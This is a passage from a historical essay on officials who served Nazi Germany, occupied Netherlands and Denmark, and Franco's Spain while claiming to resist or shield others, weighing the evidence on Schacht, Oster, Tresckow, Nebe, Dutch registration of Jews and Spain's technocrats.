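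The same reasoning applies to Schacht. The governments before Hitler had already used bills similar to the Mefo bills to pay for public works. But Luther, the man Schacht replaced in 1933, was a real alternative, and he had offered only 100 million marks. Within about five years, Schacht's scheme had provided 120 times as much. Hitler might have found another banker willing to do it, but hardly one whose name would have reassured foreign lenders and German business so well. By 1939, when Schacht was trying to slow the spending, the regime could manage without him. Funk took over the Reichsbank, and the spending continued.

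## Using a post to overthrow the regime: military intelligence and the army

The Potsdam judges faulted Schacht for relying on the army to remove Hitler and never going beyond talk. A few army officers and intelligence officials went further, passing military secrets to foreigners, planning coups and carrying bombs while doing their ordinary jobs well enough to keep them.

Their reason for staying differs from Lösener's. An official who softens a policy can point to a result each time he gets a clause removed from a decree. A conspirator may have nothing to show for years, because he does good only if the coup takes place and succeeds, while the harm he does in his job is immediate and certain. He also can't object to every order, because that could expose the plan.

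| Conspirator | Post | What it gave the plot | What the job required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig Beck | Chief of the army general staff, to 1938 | Standing with the other generals | Building up the army and planning its wars |
| Hans Oster | Senior officer in the *Abwehr*, the military intelligence service | Attack dates, false papers, contacts abroad | Intelligence for Hitler's campaigns |
| Henning von Tresckow | Operations officer, Army Group Centre, 1941–43 | Like-minded staff, explosives, a visit from Hitler | Planning the main thrust into the Soviet Union |
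| Claus von Stauffenberg | Chief of staff of the Replacement Army, 1944 | Entry to Hitler's briefings, orders to troops in Germany | Finding new soldiers for the front |
| Arthur Nebe | Head of the criminal police | Police information | Command of a killing unit in 1941 |

### Beck's resignation and the plan of September 1938

In the summer of 1938 Beck was convinced that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring Britain and France into the war, and that Germany would lose. In July he urged the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, to have the leading generals resign together if Hitler would not give way. He wrote that a soldier's duty to obey ended where his knowledge, conscience and responsibility forbade him to carry out an order. When the senior generals met on 4 August, nearly all of them agreed about the danger, but Brauchitsch never asked them to act on it.

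Max Planck had thought a joint protest by professors hopeless because others wanted their jobs. Generals were harder to replace and commanded troops, so Beck's proposal had a better chance, but nobody tried it. Beck resigned alone that month and agreed to keep it quiet, so the public did not learn of it until the crisis had passed. All World Wars' *History of the Attempt on Hitler's Life (20 July 1944)*, an account by the surviving conspirator Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff, lists Beck's resignation among several events that only gradually strengthened the opposition.

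Beck's successor, Franz Halder, was at first more willing to plot. With Oster and Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the troops around Berlin, he planned a coup to begin when Hitler ordered the attack. Witzleben's men would occupy the government quarter, an armoured division would hold off the SS, and a raiding party would seize Hitler. Most of the planners wanted to put Hitler on trial or have doctors declare him insane, but Oster and the leader of the raiding party meant to shoot him.

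The Munich agreement gave Hitler the Sudetenland without a war and removed the occasion for the coup, and nobody can tell whether Halder would otherwise have given the signal. Mommsen (2008), in *Germans Against Hitler*, treats Munich as a turning point for the opposition, which the victories over Poland and France weakened further. British records confirm the warnings that the Kordt brothers brought to London that month, but most of what is known about the plan for Berlin comes from what survivors said after the war.

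### Oster's warnings and Dohnanyi's rescue

From the autumn of 1939 Oster told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, Gijsbertus Sas, when Germany would attack in the west. Hitler kept postponing the offensive, so the dates passed without an attack and the Dutch command stopped trusting the source. In April 1940 Oster also warned of the invasion of Denmark and Norway. On the evening of 9 May he told Sas that the western attack would begin the next morning. Germany attacked as he had said, and the Netherlands surrendered within a week.

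The warnings achieved little, but they are strong evidence that Oster was working against the regime. A loyal intelligence officer had no reason to give a neutral country his own army's timetable. Oster knew that a better prepared enemy would kill more German soldiers, a consequence many opponents of Hitler would have refused to accept. The main witness, Sas, was a foreigner with no need to defend a German's reputation, although he did want it known that he had passed the warnings on.

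In 1942 Hans von Dohnanyi, a lawyer who worked under Oster, and Wilhelm Canaris, the head of the *Abwehr*, got fourteen people out of Germany by presenting them to the SS as German agents bound for Switzerland. Most were Jews or Christians whom the racial laws classed as Jews. Dohnanyi arranged to send foreign currency to support them there. Investigators came across the transfers while looking into another currency case in the *Abwehr*. They arrested Dohnanyi in April 1943, and Oster lost his post.

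So a successful rescue helped to break up the conspiracy's office in Berlin. Dohnanyi took that risk for fourteen people he could save at once. A plotter who cared only about the coup would have turned them away, much as Weizsäcker let a deportation pass partly to protect his usefulness to the opposition.

Canaris is harder to judge. He protected Oster for years and backed the rescue, and Moltke did his legal work in the same service. But Canaris also ran an organisation that prepared Germany's invasions. Hürter (2004), in *Auf dem Weg zur Militäropposition*, cites a note of March 1941 from a discussion with Oster and another *Abwehr* officer. From this note, the army group's staff learned that SS squads would follow the leading troops into the Soviet Union and carry out executions, if possible out of the soldiers' sight. While Oster was plotting against the regime, his office was helping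 to prepare the army for its crimes.

### The attempts of 1943 and 20 July 1944

On 13 March 1943 Hitler flew to Smolensk to visit Army Group Centre. Tresckow asked an officer on Hitler's return flight to deliver a parcel to a friend, supposedly two bottles of liqueur. It contained British explosives that Gersdorff, the army group's intelligence officer, had drawn from *Abwehr* stocks. Fabian von Schlabrendorff, Tresckow's aide, started the fuse, but the bomb failed to go off, and he flew out the next day to retrieve it. A week later Gersdorff armed a bomb in his coat at an exhibition of captured weapons in Berlin, intending to die with Hitler. The fuse needed about ten minutes, but Hitler rushed through in less, so Gersdorff had to defuse the bomb in a lavatory.

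Killing Hitler would not by itself have ended the regime. In the summer of 1943 Tresckow reworked Valkyrie, an official plan for using the Replacement Army (the troops stationed in Germany) in an emergency. He and Stauffenberg turned it into orders for occupying ministries, broadcasting stations and SS offices. Officers who knew nothing of the plot would carry them out, believing they were putting down a revolt by party leaders.

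Stauffenberg became chief of staff of the Replacement Army in the summer of 1944. The post let him carry a bomb into Hitler's headquarters and then return to Berlin to direct the coup. On 20 July he had time to arm only one of his two charges. The explosion killed four people, but Hitler survived. The conspirators in Berlin took several hours to send the Valkyrie orders, and officers stopped obeying them as news spread that Hitler was alive. Stauffenberg's commander had him and three others shot that night. Beck, whom the plotters had chosen as head of state, died after a failed attempt to shoot himself. Tresckow killed himself at the front the next day. The regime later executed well over a hundred people.

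### Nebe's killing unit

Nebe had known about the 1938 plan and supplied the plotters with information. Gillessen writes in *Tresckow und der Entschluß zum Hochverrat* (2010) that Oster had trusted Nebe ever since and recommended him to Tresckow. In June 1941 Nebe took command of *Einsatzgruppe* B, one of four SS and police units that followed the army into the Soviet Union to murder Jews and Communist officials. Gillessen writes that Nebe asked for the job. Gersdorff writes in his memoirs that Tresckow had pushed for the appointment because he thought Nebe was a decent man and a determined enemy of the regime.

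Hürter gives the unit's own count of the people it killed.

| Up to | Recorded victims |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1941 | 4,234 |
| End of July 1941 | 11,084 |
| End of September 1941 | 30,094 |
| 31 March 1943 | 142,359 |

Nebe returned to Berlin in the autumn of 1941, so most of the deaths in the last figure occurred under his successors. At first the victims were almost all Jewish men. On 2 and 3 October one of his squads and a police battalion shot 2,273 Jewish men, women and children in Mogilev. The squad's commander was Otto Bradfisch, Arendt's extreme example of a man who claimed to have inwardly opposed the regime. Nebe also arranged experiments that killed asylum patients with explosives and exhaust gas.

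Schlabrendorff nevertheless wrote after the war that Nebe had reduced SS terror in the area to a minimum. Gersdorff testified in 1956 that Nebe had promised to sabotage Himmler's order to exterminate the Jews and to report false figures, though Gersdorff admitted that he had no way of checking. Nebe did give the army and Berlin different accounts. He told the army that his men had joined a "large operation" against Jews in Slonim, while the report to Berlin added that they had shot 1,075 people in one day. He may have been exaggerating to Berlin or hiding the number from the army. But Bradfisch alone presided over about half as many shootings as the unit had recorded by the end of September, so invented figures can explain at most part of the total.

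Nebe's information may have helped keep the plot secret, but no one had to shoot 30,000 people for him to provide it. He went into hiding after July 1944, and the regime hanged him in March 1945.

### What Tresckow's staff read and signed

Gersdorff dealt with Nebe on behalf of Army Group Centre. He wrote in his memoirs that the staff received no reports of crimes against civilians in the first weeks of the invasion. By his account, the officers around Tresckow lost their last doubts only after October 1941, when an SS squad and local militia killed more than 7,000 Jews at Borisov.

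In 1995 the historian Christian Gerlach challenged this account with copies of Nebe's reports that the officers had initialled. Hürter later found a franker report, covering about 9 to 16 July 1941, which listed 1,330 people as shot. In Vilnius the unit had killed 408 Jews in reprisal for an attack on a police post in which nobody was injured. In a camp in Minsk it was steadily killing the remaining Jewish men, except those needed for urgent work. Tresckow initialled the report on 20 July, as did the army group's commander, Fedor von Bock, and his chief of staff. Gersdorff wrote the numbers of dead in the margin and added them up.

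On 14 August Gersdorff forwarded another of Nebe's reports to the armies under the group's command and asked them to take appropriate measures where their troops were involved. This request probably referred to a section on fighting partisans, but he also included a section on killing "Communists etc.", most of whom were Jews.

Hürter concludes that Tresckow's circle knew about the murders from the start and put their scruples aside because they wanted a quick victory. They protested clearly only after the massacre at Borisov, when the victims included women and children. Gersdorff then circulated an eyewitness report, told a senior *Abwehr* officer about the massacre, and in December had it entered in the army group's war diary that officers at the front almost universally rejected the shootings. Hürter says this change of heart came late, but unusually early compared with other army staffs.

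He also argues that the officers feared losing the war before the murders outraged them. On 21 August Hitler overruled their plan to drive straight for Moscow. At the end of September Tresckow sent Schlabrendorff to Berlin to make contact with the opposition there. Schlabrendorff met Ulrich von Hassell, whose diary records that he asked whether Britain would make peace after a change of government. The diary does not mention the murders until 1 November. This is good evidence about one conversation, but Tresckow could have cared about several things and asked Hassell only about the one Hassell could help with.

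### The critics' reply

Gillessen objects that an officer's initials on a document prove only that he had read it. Tresckow had no power to give the SS orders, and an angry note in the margin would not have helped the victims. Gillessen also points to a handwritten line on the July report marking it strictly confidential and for one captain's personal information. He infers that Gersdorff's staff had obtained it privately to find out what Nebe was doing.

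His best evidence about Tresckow's convictions is an entry for 10 May 1941 by Gerhard Engel, Hitler's army adjutant. Engel recorded that Tresckow wanted to get round the planned order to shoot captured Soviet political officers, and had said that if anyone broke international law it should be the Russians. Gerlach doubts the entry because Engel reworked his notes after the war, though the date fits Bock's diary. But Hürter found no protest against the order in the army group's files and no sign that the staff had sabotaged it.

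Gillessen is right that the July initials do not prove approval. Gersdorff's forwarding of the August report is much harder to explain, and his claim to have received no early reports is untrue. The historian Hermann Graml defended the memoirs and warned against trusting wartime military papers too much. Hürter and Römer (2006), in *Alte und neue Geschichtsbilder von Widerstand und Ostkrieg*, replied that a document from the time must outweigh a survivor's recollection when the two conflict, and called Gersdorff's account plainly false on this point.

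Gerlach accused Tresckow and Gersdorff of initiating mass crimes as well as knowing about them, partly because Tresckow had passed on an order placing Himmler's SS brigades under an army corps in June 1941. Aretin (2000), a historian and Tresckow's son-in-law, accused Gerlach of manipulating the facts. Gillessen shows that the order lent the brigades to the army as a temporary reserve, and that Himmler angrily took them back a week later for his own purposes. The order therefore did not cause their later massacres.

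Gerlach has a stronger case about the war against partisans, in which German troops killed thousands of uninvolved civilians. Tresckow shared responsibility for that war from August 1942 to August 1943. Olex-Szczytowski (2022), in *Henning von Tresckow in Poland in 1939*, adds later cases. In March 1944, when Tresckow was chief of staff of the Second Army, his subordinates herded over 40,000 civilians into camps, where up to 9,000 died. In June he signed orders to deport some 50,000 Polish and Ukrainian children for forced labour and "germanisation". Olex-Szczytowski also argues that Tresckow was complicit in crimes in Poland in 1939, but concedes that direct evidence is lacking and relies largely on where Tresckow's division was.

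The military historian Winfried Heinemann defends such men by arguing that overthrowing a criminal regime mattered more than staying free of guilt. This argument had some force by 1944. Tresckow had already tried to kill Hitler, and about half of the German soldiers who died in the war died after July 1944, as did a great many civilians and prisoners. But a small chance of ending a war can seem to justify almost any amount of service. The argument also doesn't justify the officers' service in the summer of 1941. Tresckow had gathered like-minded officers around him by then, but Hürter finds no sign that they were preparing a coup. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, Tresckow had written on a postcard that the enormous successes had driven away all his faint-heartedness.

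### How to recognise a real plotter

The full corroboration that Weizsäcker's judges demanded is rarely available for the military plots. Hürter notes that most of them are known only from memoirs or from Gestapo files, which have their own distortions. Even for the two attempts of March 1943, the evidence comes mainly from Schlabrendorff and Gersdorff, the witnesses who misled historians about 1941. Their stories support each other, but the two men were friends and comrades with the same interest in being believed.

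Oster's warnings and Stauffenberg's bomb are firmer evidence, because a loyal officer would have done neither. The regime's investigators, who had no wish to improve a suspect's reputation, also confirmed some of the earlier plotting when they found papers documenting coup plans at the army's headquarters in Zossen in September 1944. The discovery led to the executions of Canaris, Oster and Dohnanyi in April 1945.

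It also matters when an official took a risk. Halder risked his life in September 1938 by agreeing to a coup, but then stayed on as chief of the general staff until 1942 and planned the invasions of France and the Soviet Union. His agreement in 1938 does not make those four years of work for Hitler resistance.

Nebe passes these tests of whether someone really plotted, but they do not show what he did in the meantime. The most trustworthy evidence of a conspirator's conduct is what he admitted before anybody accused him. Hellmuth Stieff, the operations officer of the Fourth Army, wrote to his wife in December 1941 that he now gave orders to shoot political officers and partisans without a thought. In January he told her, "We have all taken so much guilt upon ourselves", and said he saw the army's disaster outside Moscow as just punishment. He later joined the plot, and the regime hanged him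 in August 1944.

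## Civil services that stayed in post under occupation: the Netherlands and Denmark

Stieff and Tresckow served the government that had started the war. Officials in the countries Germany occupied had another reason to stay, because Germans or local Nazis would replace them if they left. According to this shield argument, officials of an occupied country should stay so that the occupier must govern through them rather than directly.

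In 1943, two Dutch lawyers debated by letter whether judges should stay in post. P.A.J. Losecaat Vermeer, a Supreme Court judge, thought his court could do more for the population by staying than by provoking the Germans into replacing it with collaborators. R.P. Cleveringa, a law professor at Leiden, replied that judges should resign if they could no longer ask whether the laws they applied were valid. Venema (2022), in *Supreme Courts Under Nazi Occupation*, describes this as a conflict between practical benefit and "moral hygiene", keeping one's own identity distinct from the enemy's.

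The occupier usually wanted officials to stay as well. Werner Best, an SS lawyer who had toured the occupied countries to compare how Germany ran them, recommended in 1941 that a small German staff supervise local agencies, which would cooperate loyally and remain responsible for the administration. An official who stayed might be protecting the population, or he might be sparing the Germans from having to fill his post, and he could bargain with them only if they believed he might stop cooperating.

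### Two kinds of occupation

Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion on 9 April 1940. Germany promised to respect its political independence and dealt with it through diplomats. King Christian X, the cabinet, parliament, the courts and the police carried on, and the country held a parliamentary election in March 1943.

Queen Wilhelmina of the Netherlands and her ministers fled to London in May 1940, and Hitler installed a civilian administration under Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian lawyer. The secretaries-general, the permanent heads of the ministries, were the most senior Dutch officials left, and they now answered to four German commissioners. Van Setten, a researcher quoted in NL Times (2023), says each ministry had several dozen German supervisors and could do nothing unless they initialled it. He adds that the two sides often got on well and together kept incompetent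 members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, out of the ministries.

### From the 1937 instructions to the register of Jews

In May 1937 the Dutch cabinet approved secret instructions for officials to stay at their posts if the country was invaded, in the interest of the population, unless their work would benefit the enemy much more than their own people. Bakker (2020), in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*, points out that more specific articles required respect for religious belief (article 7) and prohibited deportations on any considerable scale (article 20). But most administrators first read the document after the surrender. In a 1938 letter, the justice minister had also told judges and prosecutors to remain in any event, without mentioning the exception.

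The instructions therefore left each official to decide when he was helping the enemy too much. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans made small demands, one at a time. On 28 August they told the interior ministry to stop appointing or promoting Jews. The secretaries-general objected that the constitution opened public office to every Dutch citizen. *Learning Lessons*, by the Supreme Court's current president, de Groot, describes how the Germans then changed the constitution and the secretaries-general complied.

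Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, sent out the new rule in a circular on 30 September. The circular, translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*, covered anyone with at least one grandparent who had belonged to the Jewish community, and anyone married to such a person. In Germany, Lösener had fought to raise the threshold for the main category to three grandparents.

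When the Germans asked for an overview of Jewish officials, the secretaries-general chose to send every civil servant a form about his ancestry and his spouse's. Nearly everyone filled it in truthfully. The Supreme Court's judges discussed whether to refuse. Their president, Lodewijk Visser, did not take part because he was Jewish and did not want to defend his own interest. B.M. Telders, a professor of international law, had written to Visser that the court's decision would be a precedent for everyone else. The judges signed, though one of them, Jan Donner, noted on his form that giving the information did not mean cooperating with whatever measures it was for.

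On 21 November Jan Tenkink, the Dutch secretary-general of justice, signed the letter, quoted by Joods Monument, that removed Visser from his post. Nine of the country's 317 full-time judges were suspended for being Jewish and then dismissed on 1 March 1941. Two Supreme Court judges later justified this by citing a standard treatise on the law of war, which said that an occupier could suspend judges. Venema found that an article cited in one of the treatise's footnotes, on Russia's removal of Jewish judges from Lemberg in the First World War, had condemned that removal. De Groot says that his colleagues' signatures hurt Visser more than the dismissal. Visser died of a heart attack in February 1942.

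In 1943 the occupation authorities asked the same court for information on its staff for forced labour in Germany. The procurator-general, W.J. Berger, refused and lost his post. The judges then refused too, and Jaap Schrieke, the NSB member who now ran the justice ministry, withdrew the request to avoid a conflict. By then Germany was losing the war and resistance had spread, so the judges ran a smaller risk of standing alone, and nobody can know what a refusal in 1940 would have achieved. Still, the court's members had feared that the Germans would abolish it if it protested, and in 1943 they did not.

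### Lentz's register and identity card

In January 1941 Seyss-Inquart ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, counts 160,820 registrations. The Germans classed 140,001 of these people as Jews, and hardly anyone is known to have refused.

Municipal officials copied the details onto their population cards and sent the forms to the Inspectorate of Population Registers in The Hague, which Jacob Lentz headed. The inspectorate turned the forms into a card index of Jews and gave one copy to the German agency that later selected people for the transit camp at Westerbork. The security police did not want to wait for the index, so they also demanded lists from the municipalities.

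Lentz had already designed an identity card. The Dutch government had rejected a compulsory card before the invasion, but the Germans wanted one. From April 1941 everyone aged 15 or over had to have a card with a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, according to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. Jews' cards later had a large J. Forgers had trouble altering the card because its purple background pattern disappeared under a quartz lamp and acetone dissolved the printed text. DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd* records that German experts thought it much harder to forge than their own card. Lentz also set up a central registry where the authorities could check whether a card was genuine. Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes this registry as part of what made the system so lethal.

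When the deportations began in July 1942, the Germans therefore knew the names and addresses of almost all the people they wanted. The SS drew up transport lists from Lentz's records and maps of where Jews lived, according to Kenyon College's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities*. Anyone who ignored the summons needed a false card to travel and, before long, to obtain rations.

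Lentz was a perfectionist, and his case best shows how much harm an official's skill can add. An untrained zealot in his post would probably have produced an identity card that was easy to forge. Arendt's point about incompetent fanatics applies more clearly to him than to most of the men she had in mind.

Frederiks tried to object in March 1942. Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police, had told him that the Germans would no longer discuss the Jews with Dutch officials, because they did not regard Jews as Dutch. Frederiks drafted a letter to Seyss-Inquart, translated in EHRI's *Concept letter by the Dutch Secretary-general of the Interior to Reichskommissar*, which argued that the Jews were Dutch citizens by law and that the measures offended the Dutch sense of justice. But the letter also said, "I will have to obey the order issued", so Seyss-Inquart could ignore the protest.

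Frederiks had more success with individuals. He and Jan van Dam, the education secretary-general, obtained exemptions for more than 600 prominent Jews. The Germans held them at Barneveld and eventually sent them to Theresienstadt, a camp and ghetto in occupied Bohemia. Almost all of them survived. The exemptions helped the people who received them but did not change the policy, as was also true of Schlegelberger's protection of Curt Joël.

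### What the Danish government refused

The Danish government made large concessions. It supplied Germany with food and joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism. In June 1941 its police arrested Communists, and in August parliament banned their party, although the constitution protected political association. Between 1940 and 1943 the authorities also expelled 21 Jewish refugees to Germany, and most of them died.

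But successive cabinets refused to pass any law against Danish Jews, dismiss them from public posts or register them. The Germans did not insist, because they valued Danish cooperation and believed the Danes would withdraw it. Best, who became Germany's plenipotentiary in Copenhagen in November 1942, warned Berlin in January 1943 that action against the Jews would bring down the government.

Strikes and sabotage ended the arrangement in Denmark. On 28 August 1943 the Germans demanded a ban on strikes and public meetings, and the death penalty for sabotage. The cabinet refused and resigned, and the next day the German commander imposed martial law. The permanent heads of the ministries took over the administration, much as their Dutch counterparts had done in 1940.

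On 8 September Best telegraphed Berlin to propose deporting the Jews while martial law lasted. He then told Georg Duckwitz, the German legation's shipping expert and a Nazi Party member since 1932, about the proposal. Duckwitz went to Berlin to try to stop the plan and to Stockholm to talk to the Swedish prime minister. On 28 September, once he knew the date, he warned leading Danish Social Democrats, who alerted the Jewish community. The next morning Rabbi Marcus Melchior told worshippers in Copenhagen to hide and pass the warning on.

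German police found fewer than 300 Jews during the raids on the night of 1 October. They had seized address lists from the Jewish community's offices, but most people had left home. Sweden publicly offered to take the refugees. Over the next few weeks, Danish fishermen and volunteers took more than 7,000 Jews there by boat, and Danish police often ignored the crossings or helped.

Duckwitz warned Danes of the raid, which the regime would have punished as treason, and they later confirmed that he had done so. Best's conduct is harder to explain. After the war he said he had tried to protect the Jews, but he had proposed their deportation himself in his telegram of 8 September. He had probably expected Berlin to order it anyway and wanted to strengthen his own position. After the raid failed, he could report that Denmark was free of Jews, and Germany had not lost its Danish food supplies.

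According to the historian Bo Lidegaard, cited in Aish's *Denmark & the Holocaust*, Adolf Eichmann came to Copenhagen after the raid and called off the deportation of half-Jews and of Jews married to non-Jews because Danish institutions had all refused to cooperate. This explanation is mostly right, but the permanent heads had nearly made a serious mistake. On 1 October they agreed to offer to intern the Jews themselves, in Denmark, if this would prevent deportation. The raid began before the offer could have any effect. If they had made it two weeks earlier, they might have confined people in camps and so prevented their escape by fishing boat.

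The Danish cabinet had protected the Jews by refusing to single them out, but it had rounded up and interned the Communists. The Germans took over the internment camp and sent about 150 of the Communists to the Stutthof concentration camp in October.

### Does official conduct explain the difference?

Hollander (2011), in *Swords or Shields*, compares the share of Jews whom the Germans and their helpers deported or killed in each country.

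| Country | Jews present | Deported or killed | Share | Government under occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 159,806 | 107,000 | 67.0% | German civilian administration over Dutch ministries |
| Belgium | 65,696 | 34,801 | 53.0% | German military administration over Belgian ministries |
| Norway | 1,700 | 786 | 46.2% | German civilian administration with Norwegian Nazi ministers |
| France | 310,000 | 79,721 | 25.7% | French government at Vichy |
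| Denmark | 7,851 | 477 | 6.1% | Danish government until August 1943 |

The Dutch total includes people with only one or two Jewish grandparents. Counting only the 140,000 whom the Germans regarded as full Jews raises the share deported to about 76 per cent. About 102,000 of those deported from the Netherlands died, according to Consider the Source New York. Around 50 of those deported from Denmark died in Theresienstadt, and others died trying to reach Sweden.

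A nearby refuge and a small Jewish community made the Danish rescue possible but did not guarantee it. The strait between Denmark and Sweden is about four kilometres wide at its narrowest point, while Dutch Jews were surrounded by Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Amsterdam alone had ten times as many Jews as Denmark, and the Danes could not have ferried 140,000 people, the number of Jews in the Netherlands, in a few weeks. But Norway, which has a long land border with Sweden and had far fewer Jews than Denmark, still lost nearly half of them after its Nazi-led police made arrests in the autumn of 1942.

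**Timing.** The Danish raid came 15 months after the Dutch deportations began, when more people knew what deportation meant and Germany was losing. Hollander tested timing across occupied Europe and found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship. In Hungary, most deportations happened in 1944, yet about four fifths of the Jews were deported or killed. The Danish cabinet was partly responsible for the late date in Denmark, because Germany left the Jews alone for as long as it wanted Danish cooperation.

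Hollander argues that the type of German rule mattered most. Where Germany governed through a local government, that government could offer military or economic help while stalling on measures against the Jews. Where Germany ruled directly, it had nobody to bargain with. In *The Strength of Perpetrators* (2002), Wolfgang Seibel likewise explains the differences between France, Belgium and the Netherlands by how the German occupation was organised and how far it divided up the country. In the Netherlands the SS and the Nazi Party were strong in the civilian administration, whereas the army governed Belgium and often had other priorities.

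This supports the shield argument for governments more than for officials. Hollander claims in *The Banality of Judgment* that more Jews survived where high officials stayed and collaborated than where the state bureaucracy ceased to exist. But the Dutch bureaucracy continued to exist, and its secretaries-general had little to bargain with because they had no government behind them and rarely threatened to leave. Hollander also warns that collaborating leaders helped Germany keep fighting, and so keep killing Jews elsewhere.

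### Evidence from inside the Netherlands

Croes doubts that Dutch officials' obedience explains the low survival rate. With Peter Tammes, he matched wartime lists of Jews with records of the dead and found that survival rates varied widely between places. About 52 per cent of the Jews of Enschede survived, but only 12 per cent of those of Winschoten. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so Croes rejects the idea that registration doomed them.

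He is right that a registered person could survive. But a register that was the same in every town cannot explain why survival differed between towns, though it may still have lowered survival in all of them. Measuring its effect would require comparing the Netherlands with a similar country that had poorer records. Belgium had less thorough registration, but it also differed in other ways, such as how it was occupied and how early Jews there organised to hide.

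Croes's other results bear more directly on the shield argument. The Germans replaced many mayors with Nazis. If decent mayors had protected Jews well, Jews should have fared worse in those towns, but he found no significant difference. More Jews did die where a larger share of policemen were pro-German. In Utrecht, loosely supervised Dutch detectives let many Jews go, sometimes for money. It seems that the police who made the arrests mattered more than the mayor, although a study of 47 municipalities could easily miss a modest effect of mayors.

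Croes puts much of the blame on the hunt for people in hiding. The police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them in the Netherlands, against at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number had hidden. In Limburg, in the south, they caught about a tenth of those in hiding, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate, according to JTA (2014). Robert Braun's *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019) helps to explain where people could hide, which was not the work of the police chiefs or the secretaries-general. It finds that Protestants in Catholic areas, and Catholics in Protestant ones, were more likely to shelter Jews, because local religious minorities had more sympathy for another minority and had closed networks that outsiders could not easily penetrate.

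### Belgium and Vichy France

The permanent heads of Belgium's ministries also stayed after their government left. In October 1940 they refused on constitutional grounds to issue anti-Jewish decrees themselves, but they let municipalities carry out the German order to register Jews. In 1942 the Brussels authorities refused to hand out the yellow stars, while Antwerp distributed them and its police took part in round-ups. Croes cites Jewish survival rates of 63 per cent in Brussels and 35 per cent in Antwerp. The gap is hard to explain without the role of the Antwerp police, but they do not account for all of it, because Antwerp also had more active local antisemites.

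Marshal Philippe Pétain, who led the French government at Vichy, made the most famous use of the argument. He said at his trial in 1945 that if he could not be the sword of the French, he had at least tried to be their shield. Three quarters of the Jews in France survived. But Vichy had passed its own anti-Jewish law in October 1940 without a German order, and in 1942 its police rounded up foreign Jews for deportation. It was much slower to hand over Jews who were French citizens, partly because that would have been unpopular. Many of the survivors owed their lives to neighbours, churches or a large countryside in which to hide.

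Maurice Papon, a senior official in Bordeaux, made the same defence. A French court convicted him in 1998 of helping to deport Jews from the region. Hollander interviewed him in 2004 and found his defence intriguing but unconvincing. Even if officials who stayed in post slowed deportations on average, Papon still had to show that he had slowed the deportations from his own region.

### How postwar inquiries judged the officials

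In October 1943 the Dutch government in London broadcast its approval of a new commentary on the 1937 instructions. The commentary expressly forbade officials to help persecute Jews, but by then, according to Bakker's figures, all but about 16,000 of the deportations had already taken place. After the war the purge boards could have used both documents. They opened about 30,000 files and had dismissed 10,558 officials by April 1946, but they did not examine the ancestry forms, the registration of Jews or their transport.

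Frederiks was dismissed because he had weakened the resistance to the Germans. The dismissal was honourable because he had been loyal to the queen and had prevented much suffering by staying in his post. Bakker observes that this did not include the suffering of the Jews. Lentz received three years in prison for helping with registration for forced labour and the new ration cards. The verdict did not mention the register of Jews. A court sentenced Schrieke to death for aiding the enemy, but a higher court reduced the sentence to 20 years.

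These inquiries assessed how well each official had protected the Dutch nation and resisted the enemy, without rejecting the shield argument. They left out the people whom officials had most failed to protect. The government suspended the Supreme Court's judges in September 1944 and wanted them to resign, but they replied that its own 1937 instructions had been to stay in post. The court resumed work in October 1945. Donner, who had been a German hostage and had resigned in 1944, became its president in 1946. He never discussed its wartime record in public, but privately praised a colleague's defence of it.

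Danish inquiries had to judge a government whose cooperation with Germany had parliament's support. A parliamentary commission examined the wartime ministers until 1953 and found no grounds for impeaching any of them. Danish judges sentenced Best to death in 1948, but appeals reduced the sentence to 12 years, and he was free by 1951. Denmark did not officially apologize to the refugees it had expelled until 2005, when Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen called the expulsions shameful.

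## Economists who said reform would bring freedom: Spain, Chile and Russia

Some economists who served a dictator in their own country, or people defending them, said that their work would help to end the dictatorship because growth and open markets would change it in time. These economists had no equivalent of the Allied victory that Danish and Dutch officials could hope would end the occupation. On this liberalisation claim, an economist could help without softening a decree or saving a prisoner. American lawyers who worked with authoritarian China relied on a similar theory.

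The claim that economic reform would bring freedom takes decades to test. An official who gets a clause struck out can show the earlier draft as proof, but an economist has to wait for growth, then for the regime to fall, and then show that growth helped cause the fall. The regime may have fallen because the dictator died or quarrelled with his generals. The claim is also easy to make afterwards, since most economies grow and many dictatorships end. The most convincing evidence would be something the economist wrote years before the regime fell, explaining how growth would lead to free elections.

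### Spain's technocrats

For most of the two decades after the civil war of 1936–39, Francisco Franco's government tried to make Spain self-sufficient by controlling imports, prices and investment. By the late 1950s it had almost run out of foreign currency. In 1957 Franco made Mariano Navarro Rubio finance minister and Alberto Ullastres commerce minister. Both belonged to Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation made up mostly of lay people. So did Laureano López Rodó, a lawyer who had recently taken charge of administrative reform. He described the state as the largest of all businesses. Rivals within the regime called these men "technocrats". Hofmann's *Una modernidad autoritaria*, a history of their project, places López Rodó at its centre.

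Franco reluctantly accepted their Stabilisation Plan in July 1959. It devalued the peseta from 42 to 60 to the dollar, limited government spending and bank credit, freed many imports from controls and made foreign investment easier. Income per head doubled within about a decade. Prados de la Escosura, Rosés and Sanz-Villarroya (2012) compared Spain's growth with an index of how far government policy distorted the economy. They concluded that income per head in 1975 would have been significantly lower without the reforms of the 1950s, especially the 1959 Plan, though the distortions had begun to ease earlier in the decade.

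That comparison is with Franco's own earlier policy, and the technocrats were largely repairing damage done by the government they served. According to Ara's *Truths and lies of the Francoist economy*, Spanish income per head was 67.2 per cent of Western Europe's in 1935, the last full year before the civil war, and did not pass that level again until 1972.

Many accounts say López Rodó predicted that Spain would be ready for democracy once income per head reached 1,000 dollars, or 2,000 dollars in other versions. Because the accounts disagree on the figure, they are weak evidence of what he thought in the 1960s. Spain also passed both figures while Franco was alive, yet his government was still executing opponents two months before he died in November 1975.

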